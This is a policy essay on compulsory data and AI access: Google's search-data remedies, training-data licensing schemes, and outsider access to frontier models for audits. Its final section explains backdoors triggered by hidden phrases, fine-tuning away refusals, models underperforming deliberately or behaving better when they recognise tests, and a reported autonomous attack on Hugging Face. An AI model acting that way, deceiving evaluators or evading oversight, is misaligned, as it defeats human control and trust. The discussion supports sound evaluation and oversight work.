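In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the exclusive default on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data with competitors. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) gives this right to any "Qualified Competitor" that meets these conditions:

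- It satisfies data security standards and agrees to regular audits.
- It shows that it has a plan to invest and compete in or with the markets for search or search advertising.
- It poses no risk to US national security.
- It renews its certification every year.

AI companies can qualify. Generative AI was hardly an issue at the 2023 trial, but the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) reports that witnesses in 2025 described chatbots as the main new threat to Google's search business. A licensee may use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product, and can't pass the data on without permission. The judgment doesn't expressly forbid using the data to train AI models, so it may allow uses that the European decision bans.

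Google has to provide one snapshot of its index, the database of web pages from which it draws search results. The snapshot lists each page's address, when Google first saw it and last visited it, and how likely it is to be spam. A competitor still has to fetch the pages itself. Google must also share, at least twice, the user data behind two of its ranking systems, but it does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals, trained language models or advertising data. An AI developer under an equivalent duty would share records of how people use its chatbot but keep the model's weights.

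The court also required Google to supply finished search results through an API for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use them for up to 40 percent of its American queries. The limit then falls so that the competitor has to improve its own search engine. An AI company under a similar order would use its model to answer a competitor's requests, and a declining limit would stop the competitor from depending on that model permanently.

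A technical committee of five experts helps enforce the judgment at Google's expense. Its position is close to that of an auditor who reports to a regulator. The committee can interview Google's staff and examine its source code and algorithms, which is deeper access than any competitor has. Its members can't make public statements about their work, whereas vetted researchers under the DSA have to publish their findings. Unless the court approves, members can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join. They also can't work for either until a year after they leave.

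### Price, privacy and business risk

| | Researchers (DSA) | Competitors (DMA) | Competitors (US judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Study risks to the public | Improve rival search services | Restore competition after an illegal monopoly |
| Price | No fee | Cost of sharing, plus a limited return | Marginal cost for data, commercial rates for results |
| Privacy | Safeguards for each project | Anonymised data, contracts and audits | Enforcers set safeguards with expert advice |
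| Main risk to the owner | Leaks and damaging findings | Lost customers | Lost customers |

Under the European decision, competitors pay for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital Google needs to do so. They divide the common costs, so if preparing the dataset cost €6 million, three competitors would owe €2 million each and twelve would owe €500,000 each. Google can add a further margin only in exceptional cases, for example if the buyer is as large as a gatekeeper or if Google shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting them. Small and medium-sized companies never pay this margin.

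These terms are much more generous to newcomers than those of the American pesticide scheme, under which they often had to pay half the cost of the tests. They are defensible because search data, like television listings, are a by-product of the owner's business. A frontier model is not a by-product, so a price covering only the cost of copying the weights would leave the developer to bear the whole cost of training.

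The American court treated finished search results differently from data. Google already sold results to other companies, and Mehta required it to offer competitors terms at least as good. According to FindLaw, competitors therefore pay market rates for results but only marginal cost for data. Because the court could rely on existing contracts, it avoided the long argument over hypothetical prices that is needed to set song royalties. A court could use AI developers' API sales as a similar benchmark, but there is hardly any market for the weights of closed models.

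Data shared with researchers needs different privacy protection from data shared with competitors. A researcher may have to follow the same users over several months to learn whether recommendations lead them towards more extreme posts. The DSA can allow this inside a secure environment. A search competitor mostly needs to know which results people choose, and doesn't need to know who they are.

People can be identified from their searches even when their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters identified one woman from the searches listed under her number. To prevent this, the European decision requires Google to separate each person's queries from one another. Google must also remove queries with rare terms, such as passwords and street addresses, and put each user in a group of at least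 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device. Removing rare queries makes the data less useful to competitors, because those are the queries they know least about.

### Google's objections and the appeals

AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) quotes Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, objecting that people's searches would be "exposed to unfamiliar companies, without adequate anonymization". Walker also warned of risks to trade secrets and national security. The Commission answers that contracts and audits reduce the remaining privacy risk to an insignificant level, that Google keeps its search technology, and that Google can ask for an exemption on public security grounds. Google's own method would have protected users better but removed most of what made the data useful. The Commission will review its method every two years,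 which could prevent later leaks but would not recover data that had already leaked.

In the United States, Google (2025) complained that enforcers wanted to let far too many companies qualify for the data, and that reselling it would defeat the purpose of the order. Courthouse News reported that a government lawyer urged Judge Mehta not to restrict eligibility too much. The final judgment bars unauthorised resale but allows AI companies and new entrants to qualify.

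Google appealed in January 2026. It argues that Mehta should have worked out how much business its competitors would have gained without the illegal contracts, and restored only that. The US Department of Justice replies that nobody can reconstruct more than a decade of lost competition, and that the company that broke the law should bear the uncertainty. That is a good answer in an antitrust case, but it would not justify a similar order against an AI developer that had done nothing illegal. A legislature would need a different reason, such as the risks to the public that the DSA is meant to address.

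Google also asked Mehta to suspend the sharing during the appeal, because it could not take back what it had disclosed (MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). He refused on 7 May 2026 because the terms were too unsettled to assess the harm. But according to MLex (2026), enforcers must give 45 days' notice before the first competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again. Such notice would be even more valuable before an order to copy a model's weights took effect. Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

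The government has appealed too, because Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default search engine. Google was spending $26 billion a year on these payments. It can no longer pay for exclusivity, and phone makers and browser developers must be free to change the default every year. Mehta declined to ban the payments because the companies that receive them might suffer, though he accepted that many would stay with Google because it could pay the most. A rival search engine could therefore use Google's data to build a good product and still have few customers, like the telephone makers that had free licences from Bell.

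## Proposed compulsory licences for AI training data, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission's search decision stops chatbot companies from training general-purpose models on Google's data. Much of the material AI developers train on is copyrighted text, music and pictures, usually used without the owners' consent. Several proposals would make developers licensees, who could keep using this work but would have to pay for it.

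In August 2023, the US Copyright Office asked the public whether Congress should consider a compulsory licence for training. Its May 2025 report advised against one for the time being, because developers had begun to sign voluntary licences and the Office wanted that market to grow without government intervention. If that market failed for particular kinds of work, the Office preferred extended collective licensing. Under that system, a collecting society can license a whole class of works, including those of non-members, but any owner can withdraw their works.

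### Exclusive deals as a trigger

García, who had suggested different rates for different kinds of AI training, has since designed a licence that leaves most private deals alone. It is a response to large developers buying up the best archives. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years, which no start-up could match. García's licence would work as follows:

1. An owner and a developer can make an exclusive deal, but only for a limited time, such as six months.
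2. After that, any developer can use the same content on statutory terms, and the owner can't refuse.
3. A body such as the Copyright Royalty Board sets the royalty and adjusts it regularly. It aims for somewhat less than the owner could negotiate in an efficient market.
4. An owner that makes no exclusive deals never becomes subject to the licence.

The low royalty makes this a penalty default. Suppose a publisher could get $30 million a year from one developer for permanent exclusivity, or $5 million a year from each of five developers without it. It would choose exclusivity, which earns $150 million over five years, compared with $125 million from the five ordinary licences. Under García's design, with a statutory royalty of $3 million a year per developer, choosing exclusivity would earn $15 million in the first six months and then $15 million a year from the five developers, or $82.5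 million over the five years. The publisher would therefore do better to sell five ordinary licences from the start. The penalty falls on the owner, unlike in Bert Warner's ten-cent proposal for music, which would have penalised the record companies.

The weak point of García's proposed licence is that only an exclusive deal would trigger it. A publisher could avoid the licence by offering its archive to everyone at a price that only the largest developers can pay. Peukert, an economist who favours a licence covering the whole web, notes that volume discounts and early access can also make a deal exclusive in practice. Some of the deals García worries about were not exclusive. Reddit had sold access to Google before it signed with OpenAI, and the Associated Press has licensed news to both companies. García also presents the licence as a fallback for cases where negotiation costs too much,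 but an owner that never negotiates would not trigger it.

A narrower proposal from 2026 would offer a standard, non-exclusive licence only for content that meets three conditions: it is valuable for training, its owner would otherwise probably withdraw it from the open web, and private licensing has failed because of the cost or difficulty of negotiating. A specialist forum for audio engineers might qualify, but the New York Times would not, because it can negotiate for itself. Officials would base the price on what it costs to keep such sites running. Owners could opt out, so this isn't strictly a compulsory licence. The proposal would interfere with far fewer markets than a universal scheme, but someone would have to keep deciding which sites were at risk, and some sites might close their pages just to qualify.

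### One nation, one licence, one payment

India has considered a much broader scheme. In December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published a working paper by an eight-member committee. In *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), the European think tank Open Future called the scheme probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to arrange payment for the use of copyrighted works in AI.

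LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025) explains why the committee rejected the alternatives. Voluntary licences would require too many negotiations. Opt-outs would disadvantage small creators, who often don't know about them and can't detect scraping. A free exception for commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, would leave creators with no way to claim payment.

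Under the majority's plan, a developer could train on any work it can lawfully access, and owners could not opt out. Developers would have no right to get around a paywall or a technical lock. Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, asks what "lawful access" means for someone whose database subscription permits only personal reading. If such terms limit lawful access, database owners could escape the licence by rewriting their contracts. If they don't, a developer might need only one cheap subscription to train on the whole database.

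Under the Indian proposal, developers would pay a percentage of their global revenue from the AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. Payment would start only when a developer commercialised its model, and developers would also owe royalties on models already earning money.

A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Its members would be collecting societies, one for each class of works, such as music or books. Developers would file summaries of the kinds and sources of data they had used, and the collective would divide the money among the classes based on these summaries. Each society would pay its members and anyone else who had registered a work with it.

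Nasscom, an Indian technology industry body whose members include Google and Microsoft, formally dissented. It called the fee a "tax or levy on innovation", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, and preferred to let developers mine freely available content without paying. The Motion Picture Association, representing film studios, wanted more voluntary licensing and no change in the law. Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?* reported that India's IT ministry supported the plan but suggested exempting developers below a minimum revenue.

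Scaria also thinks the scheme is closer to a tax than a licence, for a different reason. Statutory licences normally permit something that would otherwise infringe copyright, and no Indian court had decided whether training does. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. It held that, on the facts so far, training on ANI's articles was fair dealing, a use that Indian copyright law allows without consent. Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge also said developing a model would be "economically unviable" if training needed licences from multiple sources. That objection does not apply to a blanket licence with a single payment.

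The older precedents weaken Scaria's objection. India's parliament could create a new right and a compulsory licence together, as the US Congress did for piano rolls and cable television. Applying the licence to past training would be harder, because the 1909 licence applied only to later music, while the Indian paper proposes charging for models that developers have already trained. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* predicts that both developers and copyright owners would challenge this in court. Developers would owe money for training that may have been legal at the time. Owners could lose claims against developers that had used pirated copies, because the requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training.

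India's proposed licence has not become law. The government took comments on it until 6 February 2026 and planned to amend the Copyright Act after a second paper, on who owns what AI systems produce. It had promised that paper by February, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the committee had still not prepared it.

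### What a small and a large developer would pay

The Indian paper doesn't fix a rate. The table assumes 1 percent and compares a small Indian developer with a large American one.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Global revenue | $2 million | $40 billion |
| Revenue in India | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| 1% of global revenue | $20,000 | $400 million |
| 1% of Indian revenue | $18,000 | $10 million |

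The small developer could afford $20,000 far more easily than a deal like News Corp's, but it would owe the money even in a loss-making year. The IT ministry's exemption would cost the fund little. If a hundred developers of this size paid nothing, the fund would lose $2 million, half a percent of what the large developer alone would pay.

Charging a share of global rather than Indian revenue barely affects the small developer but multiplies the large one's bill by forty. Global revenue is hard to justify as a base if other countries might copy the scheme, because twenty countries each charging 1 percent would together take 20 percent. Either base would also lead to disputes over bundles like Spotify's.

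The Cyril Shroff Centre points out that Indian copyright law covers only acts in India, so a company that trains its models abroad could sell them to Indians and argue that it owes no royalty. Developers that train in India would have a reason to leave. A law could close this gap by charging for the sale of the model instead of the training, as the main European proposals do.

### European levies

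EU law already lets developers train on a good deal of online material without paying. Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining of works that the miner can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided how far this covers generative AI. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), issued that November in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, one of the Court's advisers treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He still took the view that training involves copying works and that the international limits on copyright exceptions don't call for a different reading of the mining exception. His opinion doesn't bind the Court.

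Opt-outs are unpopular. In its submission *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of that name, complains that there is no agreed standard for them and that existing tools such as robots.txt, a file telling web crawlers which pages to avoid, are not respected. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral, has called the system unworkable because copies of works keep spreading online whatever their owners do.

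In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to Parliament's summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, current copyright law can't deal with licensing for generative AI, and the EU needs a supplementary legal framework. Eunews (2026) reports that Parliament wants the rules to cover every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which asked for evidence in May and opened a more detailed consultation on 29 September. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) gave 3 November as the deadline for replies. The Commission has not proposed a law.

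Mistral's own proposal, which Mensch made in the Financial Times in March, would require every company that sells AI models in Europe to pay a share of its revenue into a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers would in return be safe from liability for training on material accessible online. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives the rate as 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue, while Torregano's *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (2026) gives 3 to 5 percent. Torregano also reports that Mistral itself faced accusations of training on works without authorisation. The French collecting society Sacem cautiously welcomed the idea, but producers wanted voluntary licences. Unlike a royalty, the fund would pay for new work, so a novelist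 whose books helped train a model might get nothing from it.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published on 10 November, proposes changing the levy into something closer to a licence. A company would owe a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying access to models trained on publicly available content, regardless of where it is based or where it trained them. Owners of such content could no longer opt out of its use for training. In exchange, they would have a legal claim to payment that they could not sign away, and collecting societies would have to manage it for them.

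Under Open Future's proposal, research and the release of open-source models would be free until someone supplied the model commercially. The scheme would not cover content behind paywalls, or systems that look up articles to answer a user's question. Most of the money would go to creators and other owners, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed part would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters, which supply much of the freely available material but often don't own the copyright in it. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs but takes sole responsibility for the proposal. The proposal does not yet specify how large the shares would be or exactly where the exemption for open models would end.

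In *The Battle for Data*, a paper for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) defends the existing opt-outs. Meta, which develops AI models, paid for the research. Biga estimates that a completely free mining exception could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output by 2035, and that the opt-out system preserves €942 billion of this compared with a system that requires permission for every work. These figures depend on how much AI adds to the economy, which nobody can predict precisely. They are also of little use for judging a levy, because no owner could refuse permission under one. Biga also argues that a change in the law would unsettle investment and that early fees could hold back young companies. These arguments apply to a levy, though a rate of 1 percent would probably not hold young companies back much.

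### What the voluntary deals show

By 2025 OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic had signed licences with content owners. The US Copyright Office saw such deals as a reason to wait, while García and Peukert see them as the start of a market that only large companies can enter. The deals fit both accounts because most are between the largest developers and large publishers or platforms. They show that large developers and large owners can agree on a price, but they are poor evidence of whether start-ups or individual writers could do the same.

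Collecting societies may provide better evidence. Peukert mentions that the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany have begun to offer licences that cover some AI uses of their members' works. If small developers can buy these at a reasonable price, much of the case for compulsory licensing disappears. Peukert is a member of VG WORT, so has a small stake in the question, and discloses past research support, in money or data, from Google and news organisations.

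The prices in the deals are also hard to interpret. A developer that believes it can legally train on public web pages for free has little reason to pay for permission, so it may be paying for a fast feed of new articles, for archives it could not otherwise reach, or to avoid a lawsuit. A rate-setting body that used these deals as benchmarks would risk charging every developer for services that a licence alone doesn't include.

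The broad schemes would also help small developers less than their supporters hope. García and Peukert worry most about high-quality archives, but many of these are behind paywalls, which neither the Indian plan nor Open Future's would open. A start-up could train on the public web with less legal risk, but would still need a private deal to use a newspaper's subscriber archive. As with closed models and vaccines, a licence alone doesn't provide access, so García's licence would reach such an archive only if the law also made the owner hand over a usable copy.

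### Control and credit

Payment doesn't satisfy creators who object to the use itself. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), a comment on an Indian intellectual property blog, cites a survey from Spain, where the government had drafted rules for collective AI licences. The authors who responded preferred not to have their work licensed to AI developers at all, though the survey was ad hoc and may have attracted people with strong views.

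Unlike the 1909 music licence, the Indian plan would not let an owner refuse the first use, and a developer could use the resulting model to produce work that competes with the original. Owners could keep control only by putting their work behind a paywall. An established newspaper can do that, but an illustrator who posts pictures online to find clients would no longer be seen by them. The Cyril Shroff Centre warns that readers would lose too if many owners closed off their sites, and suggests allowing opt-outs within the licence.

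Opt-outs would remove some of developers' training data, but perhaps not much. A model trained on millions of books will hardly change if one author opts out, though it would change a great deal if they all did. This also makes it difficult to credit a work's contribution. Nobody can count how often a model uses a particular book the way a streaming service can count plays of a song. Measuring what the model would lose without the book gives an answer close to zero for almost every book, even if the whole collection is very valuable.

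Any division of the money therefore depends on a rough substitute. If the large developer's $400 million were split equally among ten million registered creators, each would get $40, or $1 if the royalty covered only Indian revenue. Equal payments per work would reward whoever registered the most works, including people who generated them with AI. Payments based on sales or readership would be harder to manipulate, but they would favour the music companies and large publishers that Scaria expects to gain most from the Indian plan. Creative Commons would avoid the problem with a levy that supports open information in general and gives no individual owner a right to payment.

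## Model access for safety research and audits, 2022 to 2026

AI developers are the licensees in the proposals on training data, but they are the owners when outsiders want to examine a frontier model. For years they could choose who got access and on what terms. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access and fine developers that refuse. Independent researchers and auditors still mostly depend on developers to invite them.

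### Early proposals

Structured access began as a way to restrict how people could use powerful AI models. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued that developers should provide these models through the cloud instead of releasing the weights, so that they could block dangerous uses and stop users from altering the model. This also kept researchers from accessing the models' internals, so Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what researchers needed and proposed a special API with tools that ordinary customers don't get. Developers could still decide whether to offer such an API.

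In 2024 Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that asking a model questions and reading its answers isn't enough for a serious audit. For example, a model might have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a request contains a certain phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably never type it, but someone who can inspect the model's internals can look for the backdoor in other ways.

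Even a modest step beyond black-box access can save testers a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the API also returns the model's probability for each fragment of a text, a tester who has already thought of the dangerous answer can submit it and multiply the probabilities. Five fragments with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.0001, or one in 10,000, from a single request.

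### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues defined three access levels for evaluators, AL1, AL2 and AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. The levels combine the type of model access (black-box, grey-box or white-box), what evaluators know about the model, and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What evaluators can find | Security cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
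| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals or safety filters, and the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, a summary of internal tests, how the filters work | Obvious flaws and a rough upper limit on dangerous abilities | Lowest, though someone could misuse a version that never refuses |
| AL2 | Probabilities, filter scores, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Methods behind the internal tests, detailed settings | Abilities and weaknesses that ordinary questions miss | Clues to the model's size and design, and ways around its filters |
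| AL3 | All internal values, and full control over further training | Complete test reports, contents of the training data, staff access rules | Hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance in tests | Highest, because an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model |

Further training matters because a refusal doesn't show whether a model can explain how to make a toxin. If an evaluator trains the model on similar questions with full answers, it will usually stop refusing, and the evaluator can see what it can answer.

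Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for models whose release depends on the evaluation's result. They think developers could offer AL2 now without much danger. The case for AL3 is less certain because the evidence comes from open-weight models, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Closed models work in much the same way, so the methods will probably carry over, but nobody has measured how well.

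Outside evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With less than three weeks, evaluators mostly have to rely on tests they already have, and can't repeat the ones that fail. A longer evaluation may delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that outsiders test a different version from the one released.

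More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. Access to probabilities can save an evaluator time by reducing the number of attempts needed, as in the example above. But complete documents may not reveal a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about, and an evaluator with one week won't get through a thousand pages of test reports. A law that required "access" without specifying the kind would let a developer comply by providing whichever kind was least useful.

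### What European law requires

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code says that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but doesn't list the kinds of access an evaluator must have.

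The Code defines three standards by which a practice might count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which is their own interpretation. They based the levels on what companies had disclosed, so the levels will change as companies' practices do. A legal standard tied to industry practice also stays low if developers all give little access. Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

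The AI Act itself has been stricter since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. The European Commission's *Article 92*, from its online edition of the Act, lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, test a model itself. It can do so for two reasons:

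- It suspects that a developer is breaking the rules, and the documents it obtained under Article 91 don't settle the matter.
- It wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fine for refusing, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

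Article 92 doesn't mention weights. Its reference to technical means is probably broad enough to cover white-box tests on the developer's own computers, but an order to send a copy of the weights to the Commission would invite a lawsuit. The Commission still has to set the detailed arrangements, including how it chooses experts, in separate rules.

Only the Commission holds this right. Vetted researchers can apply for platform data, but a university that wants to study deception in a closed model can't apply for access under Article 92. Its scientists could pass their concerns to the scientific panel, or the Commission might appoint them as experts, but as experts they would be working on the Commission's questions. In compulsory licensing terms, the Commission is the only licensee, though it can appoint others to act for it. This arrangement suits an audit of one developer but does little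 for safety research.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 the debate shifted from how much of a model evaluators can see to when they can see it. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Whether that is safe depends partly on the company, for instance whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to warnings. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies whether models pursue hidden goals, therefore wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo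 would gain work from such a rule, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

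OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with its own task:

| Evaluator and host | Task | Time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, first of how far AI is speeding up AI research | First results after three weeks | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
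| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly a test of its monitoring | Not announced | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not announced | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

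Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In its assessment of that run, METR can choose its own priorities and examine checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

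*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, gives the fullest account of any access agreement. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing, but Transluce takes no fee. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

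Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like" access, but Transluce says its access is not. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees from reporting anything awkward. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

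The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise before release, but Transluce can share its findings about internal-only models only with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's task looked like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may still improve safety, but its assessment isn't an audit in the usual sense.

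### Who decides what readers see

In one of its first reports from inside Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that, so the right to disagree in public under these terms has some substance.

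METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions protect Anthropic's business, but the reason for them is also a safety argument, at least to anyone who thinks AI development is moving too quickly.

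Readers are therefore asked to trust METR's judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warned against this shortly before the programmes began. An accountant can certify a balance sheet without publishing every receipt because accountants agree on how to read receipts. But Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a test may only have learned to pass it. The METR case supports her, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it, which is when other experts would most want to see it.

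A legal duty could change who makes the decision. Under the EU's platform rules, a company that objects to sharing data must propose an alternative, and a public official decides. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the owner decides, and the evaluator can only report that the owner decided. Sending the full report to a regulator would be a compromise, though Cotra's objection would still apply to everyone outside the regulator's office. A committee of OpenAI's foundation will read Transluce's full report.

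### California and Congress

American law gives evaluators even less to rely on. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

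Members of Congress have proposed more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the AI newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would bring evaluators and models together:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
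- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act most closely resembles pesticide registration. A developer that needed approval would have a strong reason to give the regulator whatever it asked for. But approval comes at release, after the period that worries Apollo. Evaluators working inside the company, as in the SAFE AI draft, could cover that period. They would resemble the embedded assessors, except that the company couldn't choose them or end the arrangement.

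None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could go back to its audit clause.

### Protection for uninvited testers

Testers who need only an ordinary account mainly need protection from the developer's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

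The second promise matters because a developer that has promised only not to sue can still end the research by closing the account. A tester who probes a model for dangerous answers looks much like a criminal who wants them, and an automatic system may ban both.

American law forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and researchers asked for an exemption so that they could test generative AI for bias and similar flaws. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't affect. The Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research also doesn't restrain companies, only federal prosecutors, and it may not cover tests for bias or deception.

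Developers can object that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for testers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people whose accounts a developer has closed. Vetting is safer but favours people at well-known institutions. Anyone can appeal, but only after the research has stopped.

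Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise independent evaluators free access to study a model after its release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or publications. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Each developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so an uninvited tester may get no protection.

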